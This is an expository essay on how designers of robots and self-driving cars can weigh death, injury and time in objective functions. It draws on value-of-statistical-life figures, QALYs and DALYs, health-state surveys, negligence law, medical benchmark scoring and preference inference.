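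The word "serious" can also mean different things on different injury scales. US police officers record crash injuries on a five-letter scale called KABCO, and FMCSA's *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026) describes how the agency translates these letters into MAIS levels. Alaska's value for a "suspected serious injury" on the police scale was $800,000 in 2023, or 6.9% of the value of a death, and $1.2 million in 2024, or 9.6%. The relative weight rose by about 40% in a year, and worse injuries are not a plausible explanation. A system that predicts injuries on one scale needs weights from the same scale.

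### From dollars to hours

A money value for time turns the VSL into an exchange rate. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, cites $9.1 million for preventing a death and $26.44 for an hour of personal travel, and attributes both figures to the US Department of Transportation. Dividing one by the other gives

D/c = 9,100,000 / 26.44 ≈ 344,000 hours

or about 39 years of continuous travel. The department's 2026 slides use $13.7 million and $21.80, both in 2024 dollars, which gives about 628,000 hours, or 72 years. The weight on death relative to time seems to have nearly doubled.

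Most of this change comes from valuing a different kind of hour. In 2016, the department valued an hour of local personal travel at half the median household's hourly income, or $13.60 in 2015 dollars. With the 2015 VSL of $9.6 million, one death then equalled about 706,000 hours, so the official number of hours per death has fallen slightly since. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2011) guidance, which Goodall's article links to, gives $12.00 for local trips and $16.70 for trips between cities. His $26.44 is closer to the median household's full hourly income, $27.20 in 2015, which the department used for time spent walking or waiting.

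Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists current federal values for several kinds of travel. It identifies $21.80 as the value for local trips and notes that waiting time counts double. With a VSL of $13.7 million, the exchange rates are:

| Kind of time | Value per hour | Hours equal to one death | Years, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local personal travel | $21.80 | 628,000 | 72 |
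| Personal travel between cities | $28.20 | 486,000 | 55 |
| Waiting | $43.60 | 314,000 | 36 |

The 2016 guidance gives a plausible range of 35% to 60% of income for local travel, instead of exactly 50%. If the VSL can also be 40% higher or lower, the exchange rate for local travel could range from about 314,000 to 1.26 million hours. The department concedes that neither research nor expert opinion is "sufficiently uniform to eliminate arbitrariness". Using values from different years adds an avoidable error. For example, dividing the 2025 VSL by the 2024 value of time gives 651,000 hours instead of 628,000.

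With c = 1 for each minute of local travel, D is about 37.7 million. A system with these weights accepts an extra risk of death of up to 1 in 38 million to save one traveller a minute. These weights apply only to delay. The government has no price for a minute in smoke, and a designer who uses the travel value there assumes that breathing smoke is no worse than sitting in a car.

### Units that include duration

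Health economists measure harm in years of life, which puts death and duration on one scale. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year in full health, or a longer time in worse health judged equal to it. Ten years at a quality of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. A quality of 0 is as bad as being dead, and some health states have negative values. Researchers get these quality values from surveys in which people compare health states with each other or with death.

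The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) counts losses instead of gains:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

The years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the years each person would otherwise have lived. The years lived with disability are the number of cases multiplied by how long the condition lasts and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. The death of someone with 40 years left to live counts as 40 DALYs. An injury with a weight of 0.1 that lasts those 40 years counts as 4 DALYs, so ten such injuries count as much as that one death.

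If the person in the burning building has 40 healthy years left, the stairwell's 1% chance of death comes to 0.4 DALYs and the corridor's 2% chance to 0.8. Even if a minute in smoke is as bad as a minute of being dead, the 11 extra minutes in the stairwell add 0.00002 DALYs. The robot therefore takes the stairwell, whereas it took the corridor with D = 1,000 and c = 1 per minute.

On this scale, a death with 40 years left equals 21 million minutes at zero quality. An exchange rate of 1,000 minutes of smoke per death would make a minute of smoke 21,000 times as bad as a minute of being dead. A designer could defend a high c only if the minutes stand for something else, such as injury. Suppose again that each minute of smoke after the tenth adds a 2% chance of lasting injury, so 12 minutes on the stairs carry a 4% chance. If the injury lasts 40 years and has a disability weight of 0.1, the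 stairwell's total rises from 0.4 to 0.56 DALYs, and the stairwell is still the better route. If the disability weight is 0.3, the total is 0.88 DALYs, and the corridor is better.

Counting years also partly solves the problem of deaths improving the score, because there is no separate penalty for death that the penalty for a long exposure could exceed. Someone trapped in smoke for 20 hours who then lives for 40 years has far more QALYs than someone who dies at once, even if those 20 hours are worse than death. This works only if the objective includes the 40 years after the rescue. If scoring stops at the end of the task, the objective must add the person's expected remaining QALYs when the system rescues them.

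Both units are linear in time, so they have the same drawbacks as a linear running penalty. They can also conflict with values from other official research. A VSL of $13.7 million spread over 40 years is $342,500 a year, or about $39 an hour. An hour of waiting for a bus, valued at $43.60, would then be worse than losing an hour of life. Spreading the value of a life over only the 16 waking hours of each day gives about $59 an hour and removes the contradiction, but a designer who combines the two values without checking that they are consistent could build the contradiction into the objective.

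### A driving objective in money

Once deaths, injuries and time all have prices, a designer can add them without further weights, so Knox and colleagues suggested expressing a driving objective in money. They knew of no such objective for self-driving cars, though monetary objectives are common in stock trading and have been used to optimise tax collection. They had expected many outcomes of driving to be hard to price, but the VSL was one of the examples that made them more optimistic.

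Suppose a car with one passenger can save three minutes by taking a side street. The side street adds a 1 in 20 million chance of killing a pedestrian and a 1 in 2 million chance of seriously injuring one. With the 2024 values:

- three minutes of travel time: $1.09 gained
- extra risk of death: $13.7 million / 20 million = $0.69 lost
- extra risk of serious injury: 0.105 × $13.7 million / 2 million = $0.72 lost

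The car stays on the main road because $1.41 is more than $1.09. If the objective counted only deaths, the car would take the side street.

Goodall describes a 2014 Google patent that uses a similar calculation. To decide whether to change lanes for a better view of a traffic light, a car multiplies the benefit or cost of each outcome by its probability, and it moves if the benefits exceed the costs by a reasonable margin. The probabilities may be harder to obtain than the monetary values. American drivers crash about once every 160,000 miles, so Goodall expected in 2016 that it would take some time to collect enough data on automated cars to estimate the risk of each manoeuvre.

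The sum still contains weights, but they now come from job markets and surveys rather than the engineer, so they are easier to check and harder to adjust for convenience. Anything without a price still has a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues found that other parts of driving, such as the passenger's experience, are hard even to define.

### Dependence on income

Richer people pay more for safety because they have more money, not because their deaths are worse. If the VSL grows in proportion to income, a car that used each pedestrian's own willingness to pay would accept twice the risk of killing a pedestrian with half the income of another.

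The usual reply is to use one average value for everybody. The US Department of Transportation does this for deaths but makes exceptions for time. It prefers a single value for travellers on comparable kinds of transport, but in 2016 it valued time on personal trips by plane or high-speed train at $36.10 an hour, compared with $19.00 for other trips between cities, because the plane and train passengers were richer. A taxi company could similarly value each passenger's time by income. If the passenger in the example earned twice as much, three minutes would be worth $2.18 and the car would take the side street. The pedestrians there would face a higher risk because the passenger was richer, even though the company valued every death equally.

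Stating weights in hours removes some of the dependence on income. The department assumes that the value of time, like the VSL, grows in proportion to income, so income cancels out when the VSL is divided by the value of time. If everyone in a country became twice as rich, a death would still equal 628,000 hours. Income cancels out only if both values describe the same population, so it would not if c came from rich passengers and D from everyone.

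### Whether age should matter

A single VSL gives a death at 20 the same weight as a death at 80, whereas QALYs weight each death by the healthy years lost. If the younger person has 60 healthy years left and the older one has 8, the younger person's death counts as 7.5 times as bad. A car that minimises lost QALYs would therefore accept up to 7.5 times as much risk to the older person to avoid a given risk to the younger one.

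One argument for counting years is that death is bad because it takes away the life someone would otherwise have had, and a 20-year-old loses more of it than an 80-year-old. Another is fairness, since the 80-year-old has already had the years the 20-year-old would miss. But taken strictly, the first argument makes a newborn's death the worst of all, which many people reject. Some philosophers therefore also consider how strongly a person is connected to their own future through plans, memories and relationships. A newborn has few such connections, so on this view its death can be less bad than a death at 20.

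The opposing view is that people have an equal claim to protection however many years they have left. QALYs conflict with this view because they give less weight to saving old people, and they also give less weight to saving disabled people. If someone with a permanent condition has a quality of life of 0.7 and 60 years left, saving them adds 42 QALYs, whereas saving a healthy person of the same age adds 60. A system that used these weights would put disabled people at greater risk because they are disabled.

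Goodall points out that doctors already use measures based on QALYs and DALYs, among other criteria, to distribute donated organs. But the patients on a waiting list all need the same scarce organ, while a pedestrian is not seeking anything from the car and does not benefit from its trip. Organ distribution is therefore a stronger precedent for a robot that chooses whom to rescue first than for a car that chooses whom to endanger.

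The objection largely disappears when a decision affects only one person, as many do. An 85-year-old patient may prefer a treatment that relieves pain but slightly raises the risk of death, because they have fewer years to lose. Using that patient's remaining years reflects their own interests and disadvantages no one else. A designer could therefore use QALYs for trade-offs within one life and an equal penalty for each death when the risks fall on different people.

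### Who bears the risk

A system that minimises total expected harm can still distribute it unfairly. In Goodall's example, a car passes two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider without a helmet is more likely to die in a collision, so the car leaves that rider more room and passes closer to the one who took precautions. Another Google patent from 2014 describes a car that, when it is between a large truck and a small car, moves towards the small car to reduce its own risk. One driver doing this makes little difference, but if every automated car does it, people in small cars face more danger on every trip.

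Both results occur even when all lives are valued equally, because the difference comes from the probabilities. A designer could withhold some information from the calculation, such as whether a rider has a helmet. This would increase expected deaths, since the car would then give less room to the rider who is more likely to die. The designer could instead add a term for how unevenly the risk is distributed, but no official value exists for that.

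In Goodall's other example, the unfairness does come from the weights. A car learns from court settlements how much it costs to injure pedestrians in different districts. People in poor districts settle for less, so the car passes closer to them. The engineers didn't intend to penalise poor people and may not know that the car does. A single national value for each injury is a good remedy here because it removes the data that causes the discrimination.

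The number of passengers can also change the route. With two people in the car from the side-street example, the three minutes saved are worth $2.18, so the car takes the side street. The second passenger increases the risk to pedestrians without benefiting them. When a government appraises a road, most people who bear the risk also use the road. That makes a single sum of benefits and risks easier to accept than when passengers save the time and pedestrians bear the risk.

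### A policy value in single decisions

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* describes the value of a statistical life (VSL) as a figure for evaluating new rules. A rule changes small risks for many people who can't be identified in advance. A car in an emergency may have to choose between an 80% chance of killing a pedestrian and a 30% chance of killing its passenger. The payments used to estimate the VSL don't measure how people value risks that large.

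Defenders of the VSL can reply that software is a policy. If ten million cars run the same code and each takes an extra 1 in 10 million risk of a death on a given day, one extra death is expected that day. The company's choice of D affects many unknown people, just as a speed limit does. This reply seems right for speed, following distance and position in the lane.

The case for using the VSL is weaker in emergencies. Before the car leaves the factory, each person has only a small chance of being the pedestrian in an emergency, and people might agree in advance to a rule that minimises deaths. At the moment of the choice, however, the car can predict who will probably die. Whether the earlier agreement should still apply is a moral question, and we can't settle it by measuring people's willingness to pay $137 for a guard rail. A designer could use the VSL for routine driving and set a separate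 rule for cases where the risk to one person exceeds some limit.

### The negligence test

American law has its own comparison of care with risk. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is negligent if

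B < P × L

Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a sensor costs a carmaker $2,000 and lowers the chance that the car ever kills someone by 1 in 5,000. If L is $13.7 million, P × L is $2,740, so leaving out the sensor is negligent. If the sensor lowered the chance by only 1 in 10,000, P × L would be $1,370 and the carmaker could leave it out.

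A driving objective measured in money applies the same inequality at every step, with the passengers' lost time as B. This gives a designer some legal support for trading time against risk, since the test does not require every possible precaution. But the test only determines fault, so a risk can pass it even if the people exposed to that risk would refuse it.

Courts also don't have to use the VSL for L. Damages for a death often mainly compensate the surviving family for losses such as income, and can be far below $13.7 million. A company that sets D to the damages it expects to pay would therefore skip precautions that the department's value would justify. It would also leave evidence of this choice in its code. Goodall expects courts to reconstruct what a car sensed and which alternatives it considered before a crash, so the victim's lawyers could find D and ask the company why it was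 so low.

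## Asking people how bad death and lasting harm are

Researchers produce the quality values and disability weights in the previous section by describing a condition to people, asking them to compare it with death or with a shorter healthy life, and converting the answers into a number. A designer can ask the same questions about harms that have no official value, such as an hour spent in smoke. But the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask, and wording alone can change the exchange rate between death and time sixfold.

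### Four ways to ask

In a standard gamble, a person imagines having a condition, such as constant moderate pain, for the rest of their life. A treatment would restore full health with probability p and otherwise kill them at once. The interviewer varies p until the person can't choose between the treatment and the condition. If full health scores 1 and death scores 0, the treatment is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

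so the condition is worth p too. Someone who is indifferent at p = 0.85 gives the condition a value of 0.85, a loss of 0.15 for each year. An objective function with D and c makes the same kind of trade. However, many people dislike gambling with their lives, so they demand a high p even when they find the condition very unpleasant, and the condition then looks milder than it does under other methods.

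The time trade-off removes the risk. The interviewer offers ten years with the condition or a smaller number of years in full health, and varies the second number until the person is indifferent. If ten years with the condition are as good as seven healthy years, the condition has a value of 0.7 and a loss of 0.3 a year. A death that costs 40 healthy years then equals

40 / 0.3 ≈ 133 person-years with the condition

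Measured in healthy years, D is 40 and c is 0.3 per year. Ten years with the condition therefore count as a loss of 3 healthy years, so a system with these weights would accept an immediate risk of death of up to 7.5% (3/40) to spare someone those ten years. If c were 0.15, the standard-gamble answer, one death would count as much as about 267 person-years with the condition, and the system would accept only half that risk.

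Both questions are about the respondent's own life. In a person trade-off, respondents instead say how many other people a programme would have to cure of the condition to do as much good as saving 100 people from death. If the answer is 500, and everyone has the same number of years ahead, the condition has a disability weight of 100/500, or 0.2. This method is the closest match to the decision of a rescue robot that has to choose between people.

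According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a small group of health professionals used two forms of this method to set the 1996 disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm from different diseases and injuries worldwide. In one form, they compared extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people with a disabling condition. Someone who thinks an extra year for 1,000 healthy people is as good as an extra year for 1,250 disabled people gives the disability a weight of 0.2, but also accepts that a year of a disabled person's life is worth less than a year of a healthy person's. Critics objected to the method, and the study later dropped it.

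In a discrete choice experiment, respondents only pick the better of two options, for example ten years with the condition or six healthy years. Researchers then find the weights that best predict these choices. If each year of life adds 0.4 to an option's score and each year with the condition subtracts 0.12, a year with the condition loses 0.12/0.4, or 0.3, of the value of a healthy year. The options have to include death or length of life. Otherwise the choices show only which conditions are worse than others, and a designer can't get D/c from them.

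### States rated worse than death

*Drop Dead* (2020) points out that any state people consider worse than death must have a negative value, because the quality scale sets death at 0. The ordinary time trade-off can't measure that value, because someone who would rather die than spend ten years in the state considers even zero healthy years better.

*UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to value a state worse than death, which is to add ten healthy years before the years in that state. The respondent compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state with x healthy years followed by death. Someone who is indifferent at x = 6 would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad years, so the state has a value of (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4. The lowest possible answer is x = 0, which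 gives a value of −1.

The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes health by five levels of difficulty in each of five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. That makes 3,125 possible states. In 2023, interviewers asked 1,200 UK adults to value ten states each, covering 102 states in all. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* reports a value of −0.567 for the worst state, which has extreme problems in all five areas.

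Earlier British surveys gave quite different results. The lowest of the values from the 1990s was −0.594, and about a third of the states on the older, three-level questionnaire were rated worse than death. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), which combined time trade-offs with discrete choices from 996 people in England, found only 5.1% of states worse than death and a lowest value of −0.285. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied the 2018 and 2026 values to the same 7,169 people's answers. The population averages were almost equal, at 0.885 and 0.891. But people who described their health as very bad averaged 0.313 with the 2018 values and 0.243 with the 2026 ones, mainly because severe pain lowers the score more in the newer set. There is no outside standard for checking which set is right.

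The layout of the interview also limits how bad respondents can rate a minute. The lowest possible value is −1, at which each minute in the state counts as a loss of two healthy minutes, one because it isn't healthy and another because it is worse than death. In the worst UK state, each minute counts as a loss of 1.567 healthy minutes. A death that takes away 40 healthy years then equals at least 25.5 years in that state, whereas the rescue robot in earlier sections treated 1,000 minutes of smoke as equal to a death. If the interviewers had offered 20 healthy years before the ten bad ones, respondents could have given values as low as −2. Rowen and colleagues' model treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or worse", but it has to estimate how much worse from the other answers.

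Negative values also bring back the problem that a death can improve the score. Ten years at −0.567 add up to −5.67, while dying immediately scores 0. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) objects that prolonging the lives of people in such states counts as a loss to the population's health, although most of these patients consider their lives well worth living. In Cheng and colleagues' survey data, 1.2% of adults living in private households in England scored below zero on the new scale.

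Setting negative values to zero would understate the benefit of relieving the worst suffering. Moving someone from −0.5 to 0.2 is worth 0.7 a year, but with a floor at zero it would count as only 0.2. A better rule is to use the negative values when comparing treatments that don't affect survival, and never to use them as a reason to let someone die. When a painkiller may shorten a patient's life, the patient's own view matters more than either number.

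### When the weights change

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments, has used the new UK values since 27 August 2026. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions with the new values. The new values are higher for nearly all the conditions in these decisions, and the increase is greatest for severe ones.

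In 17 decisions on cancer treatments that mostly extend life, the estimated health gain rose by 12.5% on average. In 11 decisions on treatments that improve life without extending it, the gain fell by 37.5% and the cost per unit of health rose by 61.4%. This is because, if the value of a condition rises from 0.2 to 0.4, an extra year of life with it counts twice as much, but a cure that brings someone up to 0.8 adds 0.4 a year instead of 0.6.

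In an objective function, the switch would amount to lowering c and leaving D unchanged. It favoured drugs that prolong life over drugs that relieve suffering, even though the treatments and patients were the same. NICE acknowledges that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. It argues that the change is still justified because the old answers came from the early 1990s, and the population, medicine and attitudes to health have changed since.

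### The Global Burden of Disease weights

After criticism of its 1996 weights, the Global Burden of Disease study switched to a much easier question. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, gave people short descriptions of two imaginary people and asked which one was healthier. Their surveys covered 220 health states and included 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online.

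The calculation uses disagreement among respondents to measure how far apart two health states are in severity. If respondents split evenly over which of two people is healthier, the states are equally severe. If 69% choose the same person, the states are half a unit apart, and if 84% do, they are a full unit apart. This works when people disagree because the states are hard to tell apart. It can overstate a small difference when one state is the other plus a trivial symptom, because nearly everyone will then agree on who is healthier.

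These units have no connection to death, because nobody can sensibly say whether a dead person is "healthier". The online survey therefore used a kind of person trade-off for 30 of the states, asking respondents to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. The researchers used the answers to place all 220 states on the scale of disability weights, where 1 is as bad as death. Acute schizophrenia had the highest weight, at 0.76, followed by severe multiple sclerosis at 0.71. About a quarter of the states were below 0.05.

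The link to death is the weakest part of the method, and D/c depends on it entirely. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* describes a repeat of the survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, where the questions about programmes did not seem to produce valid answers. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) therefore combined the new comparisons between illnesses with the old link to death. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) instead included "being dead" and "full health" among the states that people compared. The scale also stops at 1, so no state can be worse than death.

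Small changes in the descriptions changed the weights a lot. The 2010 description of complete hearing loss didn't mention social isolation, and its weight was 0.033. The 2013 study added isolation to the description, and the weight was 0.215. A death that takes away 40 healthy years therefore went from equalling about 1,200 years of deafness to equalling 186. For spinal cord injuries below the neck, with treatment, adding incontinence to the description raised the weight from 0.047 to 0.296. The new descriptions are probably better, but a designer who writes a one-line description of "breathing smoke" should expect its weight to depend just as much on the wording.

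### Whether twice as long is twice as bad

All these calculations treat harm as proportional to time. For their 2015 study, Salomon and colleagues asked some people to imagine that each condition would last one week and others that it would last a lifetime. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.981, which supports using the same relative severities for short and long exposures. It doesn't show that a year is 52 times as bad as a week, because the question was who is healthier, and someone with a broken leg can be less healthy than someone with a cold whether both last a week or a year.

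Direct comparisons of different durations fit the assumption less well. In 1982, Heather Sutherland and colleagues asked people to compare various lengths of life in poor health with immediate death. For some severe states, people preferred a short survival to death, but death to a long survival. Researchers call the turning point the maximal endurable time. A person might value each of the first five years in a state at 0.4 and each of the next five at −0.4. A ten-year time trade-off would then give the state a value of 0, and a system using that value would assign no benefit to keeping the person alive for one year in that state, even though the person would want that year.

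The time trade-off can hide this pattern. Peep Stalmeier and colleagues found that people who preferred living ten years with severe migraine to living twenty could still equate the twenty years to more healthy years. They seem to have answered by taking a fixed share of the duration in the question. Consistent answers at ten and twenty years are therefore weak evidence that harm is proportional to time.

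People's judgements of pain they have felt depend on duration even less. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C, which was still unpleasant, but less so. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

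Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in a 1996 study of 154 patients, who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The patients' overall ratings afterwards depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and had almost no relation to the length of the procedure. The researchers then tested this in a trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 for the others.

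This is a problem for a designer who calculates a running penalty from people's memories. If patients give a 10-minute procedure and a 60-minute one the same overall rating of 6, the penalty per minute is 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and neither number measures the pain itself. A system that minimises remembered pain could also improve its score by adding mild pain at the end, as the longer cold-water trial did.

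Asking people to rate their pain while they feel it avoids both problems, because the designer can add up the ratings. But a pain rating of 6 can't be compared directly with death, so the designer still needs to ask a trade-off question. Some people would argue that memories matter in their own right, since patients live with the memory for much longer than the procedure lasts and may avoid the next one because of it. That is a reason to give the memory its own penalty, but the minutes of pain should still count.

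The other problem is extrapolating from years to minutes. A loss of 0.3 a year, applied to one hour, is 18 healthy minutes. For someone with 40 healthy years left, that justifies accepting a risk of death of about 1 in 1.2 million to avoid the hour. The survey asked about ten years, so it provides no evidence that people would accept that risk. A designer could instead ask about an hour directly, but people find it hard to reason about one-in-a-million risks. Asking in two steps may work better. Respondents first compare an hour of smoke with a temporary injury, then compare the injury with a risk of death large enough to think about. The designer multiplies the two answers, which also multiplies any errors in them.

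### Weights from clinicians

Experts can provide weights without naming any. The Glycemia Risk Index scores how dangerous a diabetic patient's blood glucose has been over two weeks. As *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* describes, 330 clinicians ranked glucose recordings from 225 adults who used insulin, and the researchers built a statistical model that predicted the rankings. *Association between glycemia risk index and carotid intima-media thickness* gives the resulting formula:

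GRI = 3.0 × (very low + 0.8 × low) + 1.6 × (very high + 0.5 × high)

Each term is the percentage of time at that level. Multiplying out the brackets gives the weights, shown here with the standard glucose ranges:

| Glucose level | Range (mg/dL) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Below 54 | 3.0 |
| Low | 54–69 | 2.4 |
| High | 181–250 | 0.8 |
| Very high | Above 250 | 1.6 |

A minute of very low glucose therefore counts as much as 3.75 minutes of high glucose. A designer could put these weights straight into an insulin controller as running penalties. They reflect the opinions of clinicians who know the condition well, but the researchers fitted the index to rankings and not to what later happened to patients.

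The weights also change in steps, and *Development of a three-dimensional scoring model* contrasts the index with older scores that change smoothly with glucose. A controller would lose nothing at 70 mg/dL but 2.4 points per minute at 69. The penalty stops growing below 54, so a minute at 20 mg/dL, which can kill, counts the same as a minute at 53. The index is linear in time and has no term for death, so a controller that uses it needs a separate D.

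Physicians assigned points more directly for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to grade language models' answers to medical questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build the benchmark, which is based on 5,000 conversations. For each conversation, physicians listed what a good answer should or shouldn't contain and gave each item between −10 and 10 points. A grader adds up the points an answer earns and divides the total by the most it could have earned.

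Suppose an answer about chest pain earns 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for a clear explanation and 4 for asking about other symptoms, but loses 8 for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer that does all four scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 50%, although it is safer. Under this scoring, a good explanation can make up for dangerous advice, just as benefits can offset deaths in an objective function with a small D.

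Dividing by the maximum also changes the weights between conversations. Ten points are half the score in a conversation worth 20 and a tenth in one worth 100, so the same life-saving advice can have five times the weight in one conversation as in another. A measure of harm needs a fixed exchange rate, though a score for answering well doesn't. Averages can also hide dangerous failures. According to the 2025 survey, models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than their average, and they were unreliable in emergencies. Newer models score higher, but the points still mean the same thing.

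Some expert scales give no exchange rate between harms. A framework from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), designed to help regulators find AI uses with serious harms or benefits, scores each category of harm from 1 to 5. It lists "bodily injury or death" as a single harm and lets the user decide how much each category counts. The numbers are labels for "very low" to "very high", so a designer who multiplied them by probabilities would be assuming that a 5 is exactly five times as bad as a 1.

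### Whom a car should spare

The largest survey about machines and death is the Moral Machine, an online game in which a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, after players from 233 countries and territories had made about 40 million choices. The researchers used this discrete choice experiment to measure how much more often players spared a character with a given feature. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

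The game can't be used to estimate D/c, because every option involves certain death and players can't choose an injury, a delay or a lower speed. At most, it gives the weight of one death relative to another, and even that depends on which options players are offered. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2020 that when people could also choose to treat everyone equally, most did so instead of favouring the young or any other group. The original players weren't given that option, so their choices don't show that they want cars to discriminate by age. They were also volunteers, and disproportionately young men.

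Answers also depend on the position people imagine themselves in. In surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues published in 2016, 76% of participants in one study thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants said they would rather buy a car that protected its passengers. A carmaker that surveys its customers about their own cars would therefore get a lower weight for pedestrians' deaths than a government that surveys the public about cars in general.

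### People who refuse to trade

In every survey of this kind, some people won't give up anything. A respondent who refuses to shorten their life by even a day to avoid constant pain gives the condition a value of 1, so c is 0. The equivalent in a person trade-off is to say that no number of cures is as good as saving a life. If 30% of respondents refuse in a time trade-off and everyone else accepts a loss of 0.3 a year, the average loss is 0.21 and the exchange rate rises from 133 to 190 person-years. Excluding the refusers brings the rate back to 133, but it also removes the people who value life most.

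You can't tell from the number alone why someone refused. They may think the condition is mild, believe that ending a life early is always wrong, or dislike the question. *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, an Irish study, argues that people's beliefs about being dead and attitudes to ending life affect their answers. It also raises the more basic problem that it may be impossible to compare being dead with being ill. In Philip Tetlock's experiments on "taboo trade-offs", people were outraged when a decision-maker even considered exchanging lives for money, but were more tolerant of choices between one life and another. A designer may therefore get more usable answers by asking people to weigh deaths against injuries than against dollars.

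Answers that look principled may also come from confusion. In the earlier English survey, many answers fell at exactly −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which are the easiest values to reach in the interview. Rowen and colleagues responded with practice questions, weekly checks on the interviewers and a final screen that showed respondents the ranking their answers implied. Respondents could mark answers they would now reconsider, and the researchers excluded these from the analysis. A designer should at least take similar steps, and should also ask people who refuse to trade for their reasons, because someone who sincerely rejects every trade is asking for a limit on risk instead of a penalty.

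### Whose answers should count

Health professionals, patients and the general public give different answers, and there is a reasonable case for asking each group. Salomon and colleagues' 2012 study sets out the main arguments. Professionals know many conditions and can compare them. Patients know their own condition best but know less about others. People with chronic conditions also often adapt to them, so their answers may understate what they have lost. The public pays for health care and lives under the resulting policies, so there is a democratic case for using its views.

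However, adaptation can also support the opposite conclusion. If people who have lived with paralysis for years rate their lives highly, their lives may be good, and healthy respondents may have misjudged what paralysis is like. Patients' answers then seem the better guide to how bad it is to live with the condition. Healthy people's fears may be more accurate for the first months after an injury, before patients have adapted. A running penalty could reflect this by starting high and falling over time.

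Disability weights also depend on which country's people are asked. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* notes that the health professionals who produced the original weights came mostly from rich countries, and that a later household survey in Cape Town produced weights significantly different from the 2010 ones. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries* surveyed 37,318 people and found weights that were highly correlated with the 2013 global ones, yet 55 of 226 differed by more than a factor of two. The high correlation shows that the two sets of weights rank conditions similarly, but D/c depends on the size of the weights. Halving a weight doubles the exchange rate.

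An average can also differ from every respondent's answer. If half the respondents put the loss from a condition at 0.1 a year and half at 0.5, the average is 0.3. A death then equals 133 person-years with the condition, although it equals 400 for the first group and 80 for the second. A system that sets safety rules for a whole city has to use one number, but a system that treats a single patient can ask that patient the same questions before it chooses a treatment.

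## Inferring weights from choices

People trade risk against time every day, for example when a driver slows down in fog and arrives late. Researchers can infer harm weights from such behaviour instead of asking people for them. This only works if the researchers know what risks people thought they were taking. People also rarely make the choices that would show how large the weight on death is.

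### From a choice to a weight

Suppose a driver picks a route that takes 10 seconds longer because it lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10 million. With c = 1 per second, this makes sense only if D/10,000,000 is at least 10, so the driver's D is at least 100 million seconds, or about 27,800 hours. This choice is consistent with the official US values, which imply 628,000 hours of local travel per death, but it is also consistent with a D twenty times lower.

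People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually assume that they choose the better option more often, but not always. The standard formula is logistic:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B)))

U is the score of an option, here −D × (probability of death) − c × (time). β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher score, and at β = 0 they are equally likely to pick either one.

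The researcher looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose 73% of drivers take the safer route when it is 10 seconds slower, but only 50% do when it is 20 seconds slower. At 20 seconds the two routes score the same, so D/10,000,000 equals 20c, and one death weighs as much as 200 million seconds of delay, or about 55,600 hours. The researcher can't determine D and c separately from these choices, because doubling β and halving both weights leaves the predicted percentages unchanged.

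### Demonstrations without deaths

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this idea to whole runs of a task. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, a run's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as minutes of travel or metres driven on grass. A demonstrator produces each possible run with probability proportional to e raised to its score. The researcher finds the weights that make the recorded runs most probable.

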